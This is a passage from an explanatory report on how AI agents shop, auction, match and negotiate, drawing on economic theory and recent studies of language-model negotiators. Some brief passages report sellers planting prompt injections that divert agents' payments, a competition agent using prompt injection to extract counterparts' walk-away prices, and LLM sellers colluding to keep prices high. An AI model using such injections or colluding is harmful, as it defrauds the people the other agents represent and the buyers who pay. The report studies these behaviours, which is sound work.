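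Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw, and some contacted worse ones when the list was long. Gemini 2.5 Flash explored more, sending over 110 messages per customer with the longest list, but Bansal and colleagues report in Microsoft's summary that its welfare still fell from about 1,700 to 1,350. They suggest that messaging unsuitable businesses fills the model's context and brings in poor proposals early, which the agent is then liable to accept.

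In the best-known result from Bansal and colleagues' study, models chose the first proposal they received between 60 and 100 percent of the time and seldom chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first every time in some conditions. The researchers conclude that a business gains 10 to 30 times as much from responding quickly as from offering better quality.

The result needs a more cautious reading. The companion test of list position used three identical businesses. If the proposals in this experiment were also identical, it varied speed but not quality, and the customer lost nothing by taking the first proposal. The samples also seem small, since the reported rates are mostly multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests about 15 purchases per model in each condition. The test does show that these agents seldom waited to compare proposals. It matters more to a buyer whether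 they would wait when a better offer was likely, and the fall in welfare with longer lists suggests that many would not.

Bansal and colleagues also had some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. The milder kinds were invented credentials, invented popularity, and alarming claims about competitors. The more aggressive kind, prompt injection, disguised the seller's text as instructions the agent had to follow. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of the manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although stronger injections had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. Injections often diverted all payments from GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B to the manipulative business. Invented credentials and popularity also worked on the last two.

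### Position and labels

Proposals arrive one after another, but a search service shows its results together, so position and labels can influence the choice. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock store that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the products and randomly varied their prices, ratings, review counts and labels to measure the effect of each separately.

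Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favored the top row, but GPT-4.1 favored the first column, Claude the middle two, and Gemini the two on the right. A seller that moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double its price without losing sales with Claude or GPT-4.1, but could raise it only about 17 percent with Gemini.

The next table shows how a single change affects the chance that an agent will choose a product it would otherwise choose 10 percent of the time.

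| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The store's operator assigns the "Overall Pick" label, so it can steer agents with that label as well as with the ranking. Sellers could still benefit from advertising despite the "Sponsored" penalty, because the position an ad buys can raise a product's chance of being chosen by much more than the label lowers it.

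Telling the agent to ignore position barely helped, and removing the page layout didn't help either. When Allouah and colleagues supplied the products as a plain text list, Claude and GPT-4.1 still favored the first entry and Gemini the third. An earlier update to Gemini had reversed its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a seller or buyer who had adjusted to the old version would have had to adjust again.

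Later studies find that listing order has a smaller effect in most models. Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, gave 28 models 3,600 choices between hotels and repeated each with the order changed. Five small open models picked the earlier-listed option 88 to 100 percent of the time. The other 23 responded to the hotels themselves, but their choices differed widely. Given the same pairs of hotels, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) found that moving a hotel from first to fifth place lowered its chance of being recommended by 3.7 percentage points on average, but one older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, favored the first place by about 26 points.

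In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and found that a listing's position affected the final choice mainly when the models reasoned less. The agents looked at more listings than human shoppers do and were least likely to open those in the middle.

List position can still influence newer models, though. The buyers that fell back on it in Tang and colleagues' catalog ran on two recent models. Position seems to have the most influence when the agent has little else to go on, and sellers can cause this by making their descriptions alike.

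These studies presented the options together, so they do not test what an agent does when it has received one proposal and others are still to come. The models in Magentic Marketplace date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may wait longer before accepting a proposal. A firm can test this by having two of its scripted translators bid on the same job, with the slower one to reply offering a much lower price.

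The program that checks the agent's spending can hold incoming proposals until one meets the stopping price, enough have arrived, or time runs out. It can then remove promotional labels and show the proposals to the model in random order. If the decision is close, it can ask the model again with the order reversed, and refer the matter to a person if the choice changes. A translator with other work may withdraw a quote while the firm waits for a better one, so the announcement should state when the firm will choose and ask for quotes that stay open until then.

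## Choosing between a fixed price, an auction and bargaining

The firm's agent now has a list of translators and needs a way to agree on terms that bind both sides. The simplest is a fixed price, which the service sets and the agent accepts or rejects. This suits cheap, standard services, such as an exchange-rate lookup for a tenth of a cent, where a few messages of haggling would cost more than any discount could save. But charging everyone the same price can lose profitable sales. A translator with costs of $10 who charges $30 loses a customer who would have paid $28.

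### Auctions among sellers

When several sellers can do the same job, the buyer can make them compete. In a *second-price reverse auction*, each seller submits one sealed bid, and the lowest bidder gets the job and is paid the second-lowest bid. Suppose three translators bid their costs of $22, $26 and $31. The first wins and receives $26, so it gains $4. The firm values the job at $40, so it gains $14.

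Each translator's best bid is its true cost, because the bid affects whether it wins but not how much it receives. The table shows the first translator's gain from three possible bids.

| Lowest rival bid | Bids $15 | Bids $22, its true cost | Bids $28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $18 | −$4 | $0 | $0 |
| $26 | $4 | $4 | $0 |
| $35 | $13 | $13 | $13 |

Bidding too low risks winning at a loss, and bidding too high risks losing a profitable job. No other bid does better than $22 in any row, so the translator doesn't have to guess what its rivals will do. A rule with this property is called *strategy-proof*.

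The firm pays $26 to a translator who would work for $22, but it could not save the full $4 by paying winners their own bids. The first translator would then bid above $22, trying to stay just below the second translator's bid. If it guessed too high, the job would go to the second translator, whose costs are $4 higher.

Language models don't always make the best bid. In a second-price auction, a buyer's best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to them. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested five models as buyers in this kind of auction. GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model, followed the best strategy almost exactly. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3-8B mostly bid too low, while Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to bid too high, as people do.

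Small bidding errors matter only if they change the winner or the price. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports 30 auctions with each of two small Llama models. The winning bid was truthful in all 30 auctions with one model and in only one with the other, but all 60 outcomes were efficient. In an earlier run, the software misread some bids because it took the first number in the model's reply instead of the last. A seller's agent can avoid both untruthful and misread bids by having a program copy the seller's cost into a form.

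Another remedy is to run the auction as a clock. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) describes the version for buyers, in which the price rises until only one bidder remains. For the translators, the price would instead fall from $40. The third would drop out at $31 and the second at $26, leaving the first with the job at that price. Shah and colleagues estimate from earlier experiments that people's bids missed the best strategy by an average of 9.3 percent in sealed auctions and 3.5 to 5.8 percent in clock auctions. Merely describing a sealed auction as a clock improved the bids of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

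### Collusion and false bids

The proof that honest bidding is best assumes that each bidder acts alone. If the second translator agrees to bid $35, the first receives $31 instead of $26, and they can share the extra $5. If the third joins them, the price can rise to the firm's ceiling of $40. The second-price rule also discourages bidders from breaking such an agreement. To take the job from the first translator, the second would have to bid below $22, and would then receive $22 for work that costs it $26. If winners received their own bids, the first translator would have to bid about $30 to profit from the agreement, and the second could break it by bidding $29. A party that secretly runs both services can raise the price in the same way without needing another bidder to agree.

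The buyer can also cheat if it opens the bids itself, since the firm could invent a bid of $22.01 and pay that instead of $26. Translators who expect this have a reason to bid above their costs. To prevent false bids of this kind, the firm can have every bidder publish a digital fingerprint of its bid before anyone reveals a price, so nobody can tailor a false bid to the real ones. The firm could still plant a false bid beforehand, but that bid might win and leave the firm without a translator.

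Some bidders never intend to do the work. Such a service could bid $1, win, and collect $22 if the firm pays in advance, so the firm should pay only after delivery or require a deposit.

The cheapest honest bidder may also be the wrong choice. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026) describes an auction among providers of language models that differ in both cost and chance of success, with payment made after the result is evaluated. Suppose the $22 translator succeeds 70 percent of the time and the $26 translator 95 percent. An auction on price alone would pick the first, but on a job worth $40 its expected surplus is 0.70 × 40 − 22 = $6, compared with 0.95 × 40 − 26 = $12 for the second.

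### Double auctions

For interchangeable goods, such as an hour on a particular type of processor, many buyers and sellers can use a *continuous double auction*, as most large financial exchanges do. Buyers post bids and sellers post asking prices whenever they like. If the lowest asking price is $2.10 and a buyer bids that much, the buyer and seller trade at once. The *equilibrium price* is the one at which buyers want as many units as sellers offer. None of the traders knows this price, yet in experiments that the economist Vernon Smith published in 1962, small groups of inexperienced people soon traded close to it.

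Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, tested how much this depends on the traders' intelligence by replacing people with programs that posted random prices. They measured efficiency, the share of the largest possible surplus that the traders obtained. When the programs could post any price, prices never settled. But when the rules stopped buyers from bidding above their values and sellers from asking less than their costs, efficiency rose close to 100 percent. The firm's checking program imposes the same kind of limit on its agent.

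The result is less general than it first appeared. Foresight's *Studies of interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems*, a 2011 review for the British government, describes a later analysis in which Dave Cliff, one of its contributors, showed that the random traders approached the equilibrium price only because of how supply and demand varied with price in those experiments. Under other ordinary conditions, their prices would settle elsewhere. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* repeated the experiment and traced the high efficiency to a detail of the trading rules that others had overlooked. The choice of rules therefore matters more, since a small change can undo that efficiency.

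Efficient rules don't ensure that everyone gains equally. In *Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction* (2001), Das, Hanson and colleagues at IBM put people and programs in the same market for the first time. Some programs set their prices using a profit margin, which they adjusted as the market moved. The others estimated from recent trades how likely traders were to accept each price, then chose the price with the highest expected gain.

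According to Foresight, the programs earned 102.6 percent of what they would have earned across six experiments if every trade had taken place at the equilibrium price, and the people earned 87.6 percent. A group can exceed 100 percent only at the other group's expense. Prices also stayed far from equilibrium, although they had converged on it in markets with only people or only programs. Foresight attributes the programs' lead mainly to speed. In its own experiments, the lead was no longer clear when orders arrived gradually instead of all at once.

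Language models have so far been poor traders in these markets. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated Vernon Smith's experiment with 11 buyers and 11 sellers that all used the same model. Average efficiency in each of five rounds was between 79 and 91 percent for GPT-5.4 mini, between 58 and 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and between 36 and 67 percent for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's traders often improved their offers by a cent at a time without ever closing the gap between bids and asks. Random traders avoid this because they sometimes make a large concession by chance, so an exchange for language models might do better with a larger minimum price step.

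Sellers may also keep prices up. In *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets*, Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub (2026) saw language-model sellers push prices above equilibrium in a simulated energy market. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) reports that sellers collude more when they can message one another.

### Matching without prices

Sometimes the price is already settled, and all that remains is to decide who works with whom. Suppose five firms each need a translator by morning. Five translators are available, and each charges $25 and has time for one job. The firms rank the translators by quality, and the translators rank the firms by how much they like the work.

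Under *deferred acceptance*, each firm applies to its first choice. Each translator provisionally keeps the applicant it ranks highest and rejects the others, who apply to their next choices. A translator can drop a provisional partner if a better one applies, and the pairs become final when no firm has another application to make. The result is *stable* if no firm and translator would both prefer each other to their assigned partners, since such a pair would have a reason to abandon the arrangement. Under *random serial dictatorship*, a simpler rule, the firms take turns in random order, and each picks its favorite remaining translator. This is *efficient* for the firms, since no other assignment would help one firm without hurting another, but it ignores the translators' preferences and may be unstable. Both rules are strategy-proof for the firms.

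*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared five matching rules with two forms of free negotiation. Each market had five applicants and five places, and every agent knew everyone's rankings. The agents used GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash and acted as job seekers and companies, students and high schools, or parents and nurseries. Negotiators had up to 30 rounds to talk, apply, and accept or reject. The two models, three settings and five sets of rankings gave 30 conditions per procedure, and the researchers ran each condition 100 times.

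| Procedure | Stable results | Efficient results |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | At least 86% in every condition | Depends on the rankings |
| Random serial dictatorship | Depends on the rankings | At least 99% in every condition |
| Negotiation in random pairs | At most 60% in any condition | At most 46% in any condition |
| Negotiation with partners that applicants choose | Mostly below 70%, but 99–100% in three conditions | Mostly below 70%, but 84–93% for GPT-5.2 with one set of rankings |

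The agents were also more honest than people. In tests using two sets of rankings from an earlier experiment on people, an average of 95 percent of the agents acting as applicants reported their true preferences under deferred acceptance, compared with about 55 percent of the human subjects. Even under a variant that favors applicants more but is not strategy-proof, 87 percent of these agents were honest, compared with about 70 percent of people.

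Under the Boston rule, which makes each acceptance final immediately, an applicant who tries for a popular place and fails may find its second choice already taken. The agents often misreported their preferences under this rule, and many got better places by doing so. Under top trading cycles, in which applicants in effect exchange their priorities, honesty is always the best strategy, yet Gemini's agents were honest only about 70 to 90 percent of the time. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the procedure may be too complicated for the models, in which case a proof that honesty is the best strategy is of limited use.

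Some agents named the rule and its best strategy in their reasoning, though the prompt had mentioned neither, so they may do worse with an unfamiliar rule. The comparison also puts negotiation at a disadvantage, because the matching rules worked directly from submitted rankings and GPT-5.2 ran with its extra reasoning turned off. In practice, a matching rule needs someone to collect the rankings, which brings back an intermediary. It also needs several buyers at the same time, and a firm with one urgent contract can't wait for four others.

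### Bargaining with one seller

If only one translator can do the job, no rival bid sets the price. The firm gains by pretending that the job is worth less than $40, the translator gains by exaggerating its cost, and if both overdo it they miss a worthwhile deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining rule always prevents this if the following conditions hold:

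- One buyer and one seller are trading one item for money, and each cares only about its average gain.
- Each knows its own value but not the other's, and the two values are independent.
- Each value can lie anywhere in a range, and the ranges overlap, so a trade may or may not be worthwhile.
- Either side can refuse to take part if it expects to lose.
- Nobody else subsidizes the trade.

The idea behind the second-price auction can give a buyer and a seller every reason to be honest, but only if an outsider subsidizes the trade. The buyer pays the seller's reported cost and the seller receives the buyer's reported value, so neither side's report affects its own price. If the job is worth $40 and costs $10, the buyer pays $10, the seller receives $40, and the outsider has to provide the missing $30, which is the entire surplus.

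Myerson and Satterthwaite worked out what trade is possible without a subsidy when the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to fall anywhere in the same range, say $0 to $40. Under one of the best rules, both sides name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint of the two prices if the buyer's is higher. They then trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least $10. For example, a seller with a cost of $20 asks for $23.33 and a buyer with a value of $28 offers $22, so they don't trade and lose the $8 surplus.

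If every worthwhile trade took place, the average surplus would be $6.67 per pair, counting pairs with no worthwhile trade as zero. The best bargaining rule yields $5.63, and a fixed price of $20 yields $5.00. Even ideal bargaining therefore adds only about 63 cents, which the cost of a long exchange of messages could cancel out. On contracts a thousand times as large, it would add $625. Fixed prices also do reasonably well in less simple cases. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) showed that a fixed price can capture at least half of the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

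The theorem covers every possible bargaining procedure, so a more capable language model can't get around it, but changing one of its conditions can avoid the impossibility. If everyone knows that the work never costs more than $20 and is always worth at least $30, a price of $25 suits every pair. An outsider can also fix the price, if the goal is only to complete the trades that both sides want at that price. *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices* (Segal-Halevi and Hassidim, 2017) proves that the impossibility returns when there are several units or several types of goods.

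Bargaining is more useful when the price isn't the only term. If translating the defined terms consistently costs the translator $3 and is worth $8 to the firm, agreeing to it adds $5 to the surplus, however they divide it. An auction can capture that gain only if the firm has already decided how many dollars each term is worth and scores the bids accordingly. When they bargain, the two sides can discover terms that the firm didn't think to list, such as a discount for letting the translator deliver the last two pages an hour late.

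## Negotiating price and terms

Suppose only one translator can deliver the contract by morning. The job costs the translator $22 and is worth $40 to the firm, so they have a surplus of $18 to divide, and any price between $22 and $40 leaves both better off than no deal. Neither side can see the other's figure, so neither can calculate the midpoint of $31, which would look fair. An agent can use the rules below to decide what to offer next. They differ mainly in how much the agent has to know about its counterparty.

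### Patience and the first offer

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analyzed bargaining in which two sides take turns making offers until one accepts, and each round of delay reduces the deal's value to both. Each side has a *discount factor*, the fraction of a gain's value that remains after a wait of one round. With a factor of 0.9, a gain of $10 next round is worth $9 now.

The best offer is just good enough that the other side gains nothing by refusing it and making its own offer next round. Let *b* be the price the firm offers on its turn, *s* the price the translator asks on its turn, and *db* and *ds* the buyer's and seller's discount factors. Then:

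*b* − 22 = *ds* × (*s* − 22)

40 − *s* = *db* × (40 − *b*)

Solving the two equations gives the buyer's share of the surplus when the buyer makes the opening offer:

(1 − *ds*) / (1 − *db* × *ds*)

| Buyer's factor | Seller's factor | Buyer's share | Price if the buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 52.6% | $30.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 71.4% | $27.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 35.7% | $33.57 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 50.3% | $30.95 |

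When both factors are 0.9, the translator would ask $31.47 if it went first, so making the first offer is worth about 95 cents to either side. That advantage almost disappears between programs that answer in seconds, because they lose little by waiting another round. A side loses much more by being impatient. A firm with a deadline in the morning is probably in the position shown in the third row, which is a good reason to start negotiating early.

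In this model, the translator accepts the opening offer, but only because both sides know the value, the cost and both discount factors. If the firm doesn't know the translator's cost, the translator can refuse a reasonable offer to suggest that its cost is high, and the two start to haggle.

### Deciding who concedes

In 1930 the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed that the side that can tolerate less risk of the talks collapsing should concede. Suppose the firm has offered $26 and the translator is asking $34. The firm would gain $14 at its own price and $6 at the translator's. If the talks would collapse with probability *r* when the firm insists on $26, its expected gain from insisting is (1 − *r*) × $14. That beats a certain $6 as long as *r* is below 8/14, or about 0.57. The translator would gain $12 at its own price and $4 at the firm's, so it can tolerate a risk of up to 8/12,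 or about 0.67. The firm's limit is lower, so the firm concedes.

It should concede just enough that the translator has the lower figure, which here means offering slightly more than $28. The translator then has to concede next. If both continue in small steps, they meet at $31, where the product of their gains is largest (9 × 9 = 81).

An agent using this rule has to estimate the other side's gains, so the other side can profit by lying. Suppose the translator overstates its cost by $6 and convinces the firm's agent that the job costs $28. If both then follow the rule as if that were true, they agree on $34, which is $3 more than the translator would have received by telling the truth.

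### Conceding on a schedule

An agent that knows nothing about its counterparty can still raise its offer as time runs out. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings set out a family of such schedules in 1998. In a simplified form,

offer = opening + *t*^(1/β) × (final − opening)

where *t* is the share of the available time that has passed, from 0 to 1, and β sets the shape of the curve. The table shows the firm's offers if it opens at $20 and is prepared to end at $40.

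| β | A quarter of the way | Halfway | 80% of the way | At the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | $20.63 | $23.54 | $31.45 | $40 |
| 1 | $25.00 | $30.00 | $36.00 | $40 |
| 3 | $32.60 | $35.87 | $38.57 | $40 |

Negotiation researchers call a schedule with β above 1 a *conceder* and one with β below 1 *Boulware*, after a General Electric executive known for take-it-or-leave-it wage offers.

In *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026) compared concession schedules for a broker who buys transport from trucking companies. They tested each schedule in 21,000 negotiations with simulated truckers who ranged from cooperative to stubborn. A Boulware broker (β = 0.6) closed 66.0 percent of its negotiations and, in those deals, saved 72.2 percent of the range between its highest and lowest permitted prices. A conceder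 (β = 2) closed 72.3 percent but saved only 63.6 percent of the range. If a failed negotiation counts as a saving of zero, the average saving is 47.7 percent for the Boulware broker and 46.0 percent for the conceder. Because these averages are so close, the choice should depend on how much harm a failed negotiation would do. The translation firm has no alternative tonight, so it should lean toward conceding early.

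The limit may also change during the talks. Suppose the firm is halfway along the straight-line schedule, at $30, when it learns of a fallback that lowers its final price to $32. The new schedule would put its next offer at about $27, and withdrawing a better offer looks like bad faith. Nguyen and colleagues solve this by finding the point on the new schedule that matches the last offer, rounding up to the next whole round, and continuing from there. With ten rounds, the firm's next offers would be $30.80 and then $32. If its last offer had already been above $32, the firm would repeat that offer.

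One weakness of a schedule is that a translator can recognize it, wait for the last round and collect $40. Nguyen and colleagues' broker concedes only toward a target price and uses its maximum as its walk-away point. The firm could likewise end its schedule at $34 and keep the remaining $6 in reserve.

### Trading one term for another

The methods described so far cover only price, where one side's gain is the other's loss. When there are several terms to negotiate, each side can concede on those that matter less to it in return for gains on those that matter more. Negotiators call this *log-rolling*.

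Consistent terms, as before, are worth $8 to the firm and cost the translator $3. Suppose a day of free corrections is worth $4 to the firm and costs the translator $6. The firm has asked for both, and the translator has offered neither. A compromise that includes only the corrections lowers the surplus from $18 to $16, while one that includes only the consistent terms raises it to $23.

The firm's agent doesn't know the translator's costs, but it can make several offers at once that are all worth the same to the firm.

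| Offer | Firm's gain | Translator's gain |
|---|---|---|
| $30, no extras | $10 | $8 |
| $38, with consistent terms | $10 | $13 |
| $34, with a day of corrections | $10 | $6 |

The translator would choose the $38 offer, and the firm would learn from that choice which extra is cheap to provide. The agent can then ask for part of the added surplus, for example by proposing the same package at $36. An agent that considered only price would have judged $30 to be the best deal. To make such offers, the agent needs the firm to have put a dollar value on each term beforehand.

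### How much the prompt matters

A language-model agent may follow none of these rules. It usually gets a goal, some private figures and perhaps advice on how to behave. In February 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) held an online competition to find out which advice works. Entrants wrote prompts for negotiating agents, which all ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Each agent met every other in three simulated negotiations, over a rental contract, a job offer and the price of a chair. The first two involved several terms, so the agents could trade concessions.

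*The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* (Walsh) gives a total of more than 180,000 negotiations. An earlier analysis, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), covers about 120,000, with 253 entrants. The researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, rate every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests).

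Agents with warm prompts reached more deals. In negotiations over several terms, they also earned more points on average, because colder agents failed to reach a deal more often, which lowered their averages. In the negotiations that ended in a deal, though, warm agents earned fewer points. Dominant agents earned more in the deals they made but created less value for the two sides together.

Selection may explain part of the warm agents' disadvantage within deals. An agent that rescues a difficult negotiation adds a poor deal to its average, while a colder agent's failures drop out of the comparison. Warmth also wasn't assigned at random, and people who wrote friendly prompts may have written better prompts in other ways. Walsh quotes a caveat from Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to keep talking anyway. The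 translation firm is close to that position, so a translator might lose nothing by being brusque.

The overall winner's prompt required its agent to prepare before making an offer by listing its goals, valuing each item, setting a walk-away price, considering what the other side might want and comparing several strategies. The agent closed 81 percent of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for joint value and the 93rd for value claimed.

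The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection to get its counterparts to reveal what they would accept, then pressed them whenever they offered less. Those counterparts rated the experience among the worst in the competition, which lowered the agent's overall score. It might face no penalty in a market without such ratings.

Earlier work also found that aggressive agents get better terms but close fewer deals. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) had one copy of GPT-4 offer to split $100 with another copy, which was told to be cunning and insulting. The insulting copy got the larger share in 82 percent of the games that had a winner, but its average payoff was about the same as without the instruction because more of its negotiations ended without a deal. Pretending to be desperate worked better, raising payoffs by 20 percent against an ordinary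 GPT-4. Current models may be harder to sway this way, and the MIT results may not apply to them either, since GPT-4o-mini was a small, inexpensive model even in 2025.

### Project Deal

MIT varied the prompts while keeping the model constant. Anthropic instead varied the model in Project Deal, an office market that it ran in December 2025 and described in April 2026. The company interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then ran four copies of the market in parallel with the same people, belongings and instructions. In two copies, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. One of these was the real market, and the employees carried out its 186 deals. In the other two copies, each employee had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.

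Many items sold more than once, so Anthropic could compare prices for the same item. Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These are large differences in a market where the median price was $12. An old folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Employees with Opus also completed about two more deals each than those with Haiku.

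The price estimates compare only completed sales. If Opus was better at finding eager buyers, some of its price advantage came from search rather than bargaining. The difference in the number of deals doesn't have this problem because Anthropic randomly assigned the models in the mixed markets.

The employees with the weaker model seem not to have noticed. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they and their colleagues rated deals made by Opus at 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku at 4.06. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. That split could easily be chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a real preference. It is still plausible that people didn't notice, because someone who receives $38 for a bicycle ordinarily can't know that another agent would have sold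 it for $65.

In Anthropic's experiment, instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect. Sellers who gave them received about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews. Buyers who gave them didn't pay less. In the MIT competition, however, agents running on the same model got very different results depending on their prompts. This may be because the instructions were of different kinds. Anthropic's employees mostly described a bargaining style in an interview lasting less than ten minutes, while the MIT winner wrote out a procedure for preparing to negotiate. A good procedure may help even if a request to "negotiate hard" doesn't.

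Project Deal was a pilot with volunteers from the company that makes the models. Each had $100 to spend and traded with colleagues they would see again, and nobody was trying to trick the agents. Because both models came from the same company, the results don't show whether a better model also gets better deals against another company's. The difference was smaller in the simulated shopping in Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, where buyers with weaker agents tended to pay around 2 percent more for retail goods than when the two agents were equally capable.

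### Patience and vendors in supply contracts

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) put models from different companies against one another. In their simulation, a shop negotiated with a supplier over how many units to order and the total price. Only the shop knew whether demand would be high or low. The agents could talk freely but had to put their offers in fixed fields. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba took part in 9,840 negotiations.

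In the main experiment, where each model bargained with a copy of itself, 98.9 percent of negotiations ended in a deal, and the agents obtained 95.4 percent of the largest possible surplus. They took about three rounds on average, whereas fully rational agents would have needed 1.25. The companies' most capable models took longer than the weakest ones but wrote better contracts.

The next table shows the share of the surplus that each company's strongest model won. The buyer's share for Qwen3-Max against other models is calculated from Liang and Xu's results for each pair.

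| Model | As buyer, against a copy of itself | As buyer, against the other two models | As seller, against the other two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 54.7% | 43.3% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 53.9% | 66.7% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.4% | about 60% | 27.3% |

Qwen3-Max got a large share as a buyer in the first column because the seller was also Qwen3-Max, which conceded too easily in that role. Gemini-3-Pro did best against other companies' models, as both buyer and seller. In Liang and Xu's records, it opened by claiming 82 to 92 percent of the surplus, while GPT-5.2 reasoned more about fair splits. A firm should therefore test its agent against several vendors' models as well as against itself.

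Liang and Xu also told both agents each other's discount factors, so the results can be compared with theory. When the buyer's factor was 0.4 and the seller's 0.9, rational bargaining would have given the buyer about 13 percent of the surplus, but the buyers got 40.2 percent. When the factors were reversed, the theoretical share was about 91 percent, and the buyers got 70.9 percent. Buyers did better when they were the more patient side, but every result was closer to an even split than theory predicts.

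The four factors that Liang and Xu varied in the main experiment together explained only 15 percent of the variation in the buyer's share, and patience accounted for 90 percent of that explained portion. The rest of the variation came from other sources, including differences between vendors.

A firm can write any discount factor into its agent's prompt, even one that differs from its true factor. When the true factor was 0.9, all nine models did best on average as sellers if the prompt stated it accurately, but five of them did better as buyers with a lower one. These results may not carry over to an open network. The experiment gave each agent the other's factor as a fact, but a real translator has no reason to believe a firm that says it can wait.

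The most serious failures came from accepting deals that would lose money, rather than from haggling. Every prompt included an instruction to refuse such deals, but the weakest model from each company accepted them in 19.2 percent of negotiations on average. GPT-4o-mini, the model used throughout the MIT competition, did so in 36.2 percent. The strongest models never did so against copies of themselves, and only three of their 1,440 negotiations with one another ended in such a deal, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller. Most of the errors were made by buyers that agreed to pay more than they could expect to earn from the goods, which a few lines of code could have detected.

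*LLM Rationalis?* compared people with four language models and found less benefit from capability. The models started from extreme prices and failed to adapt to their bargaining position, and stronger models did no better than weaker ones. This study and Liang and Xu's may be measuring different skills. In Liang and Xu's main experiment, stronger models did better mainly by choosing quantities and avoiding losses, and capability explained little about how the two sides divided the surplus.

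### Language models against formulas

If models are unreliable at setting prices, a formula might do better. De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, tested this in a simulated freight market. Shippers, who buy transport, negotiated with several carriers at once, and a form of deferred acceptance then decided which agreed deals would stand. The researchers built nine programs without language models, ranging from a plain concession schedule to programs that calculated the offer with the highest expected gain, imitated such calculations, or learned by trial and error.

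They then tested nine open language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, alongside three of those programs. The language models earned significantly less than the two strongest programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and never earned significantly more. Against the plain schedule, they lost ten comparisons and won four, and four were undecided. Two of the wins went to models that seldom closed a deal, so they scored zero on most days while the schedule lost money on average.

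These results are weak evidence of how the best current models would perform. The nine models were small or old, each had a single prompt, and all ran on one desktop computer. One of the largest, DeepSeek-R1 70B, closed only 2.5 percent of its deals, mainly because its answers took longer than the 90-second limit. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest average profit of any shipper in its test, $1,264 compared with $1,163 for the plain schedule, but the difference could be due to chance. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues work for a company that develops automated freight negotiation.

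Their tournament among the nine programs may be more useful to the translation firm, which is a buyer. When shippers and carriers were equally numerous, eight of the nine shipper programs, including the plain schedule, earned profits too similar to tell apart. Sophistication helped carriers more, but sophisticated programs could also fail in new ways. One had learned by bargaining with a single opponent at a time, so its training had never included losing an agreed deal to a rival. As a carrier, it ended up with a job in 62 percent of negotiations in the balanced market, but in only 16 percent when carriers had to compete for scarce shippers.

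Programs that learn about their opponents can do well in some settings. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), published by Google DeepMind, compared 216 people, several language models and a set of statistical programs of this kind in the same trading games. The statistical programs obtained the most surplus, with aggressive proposals that the other players often rejected. People and language models obtained similar totals.

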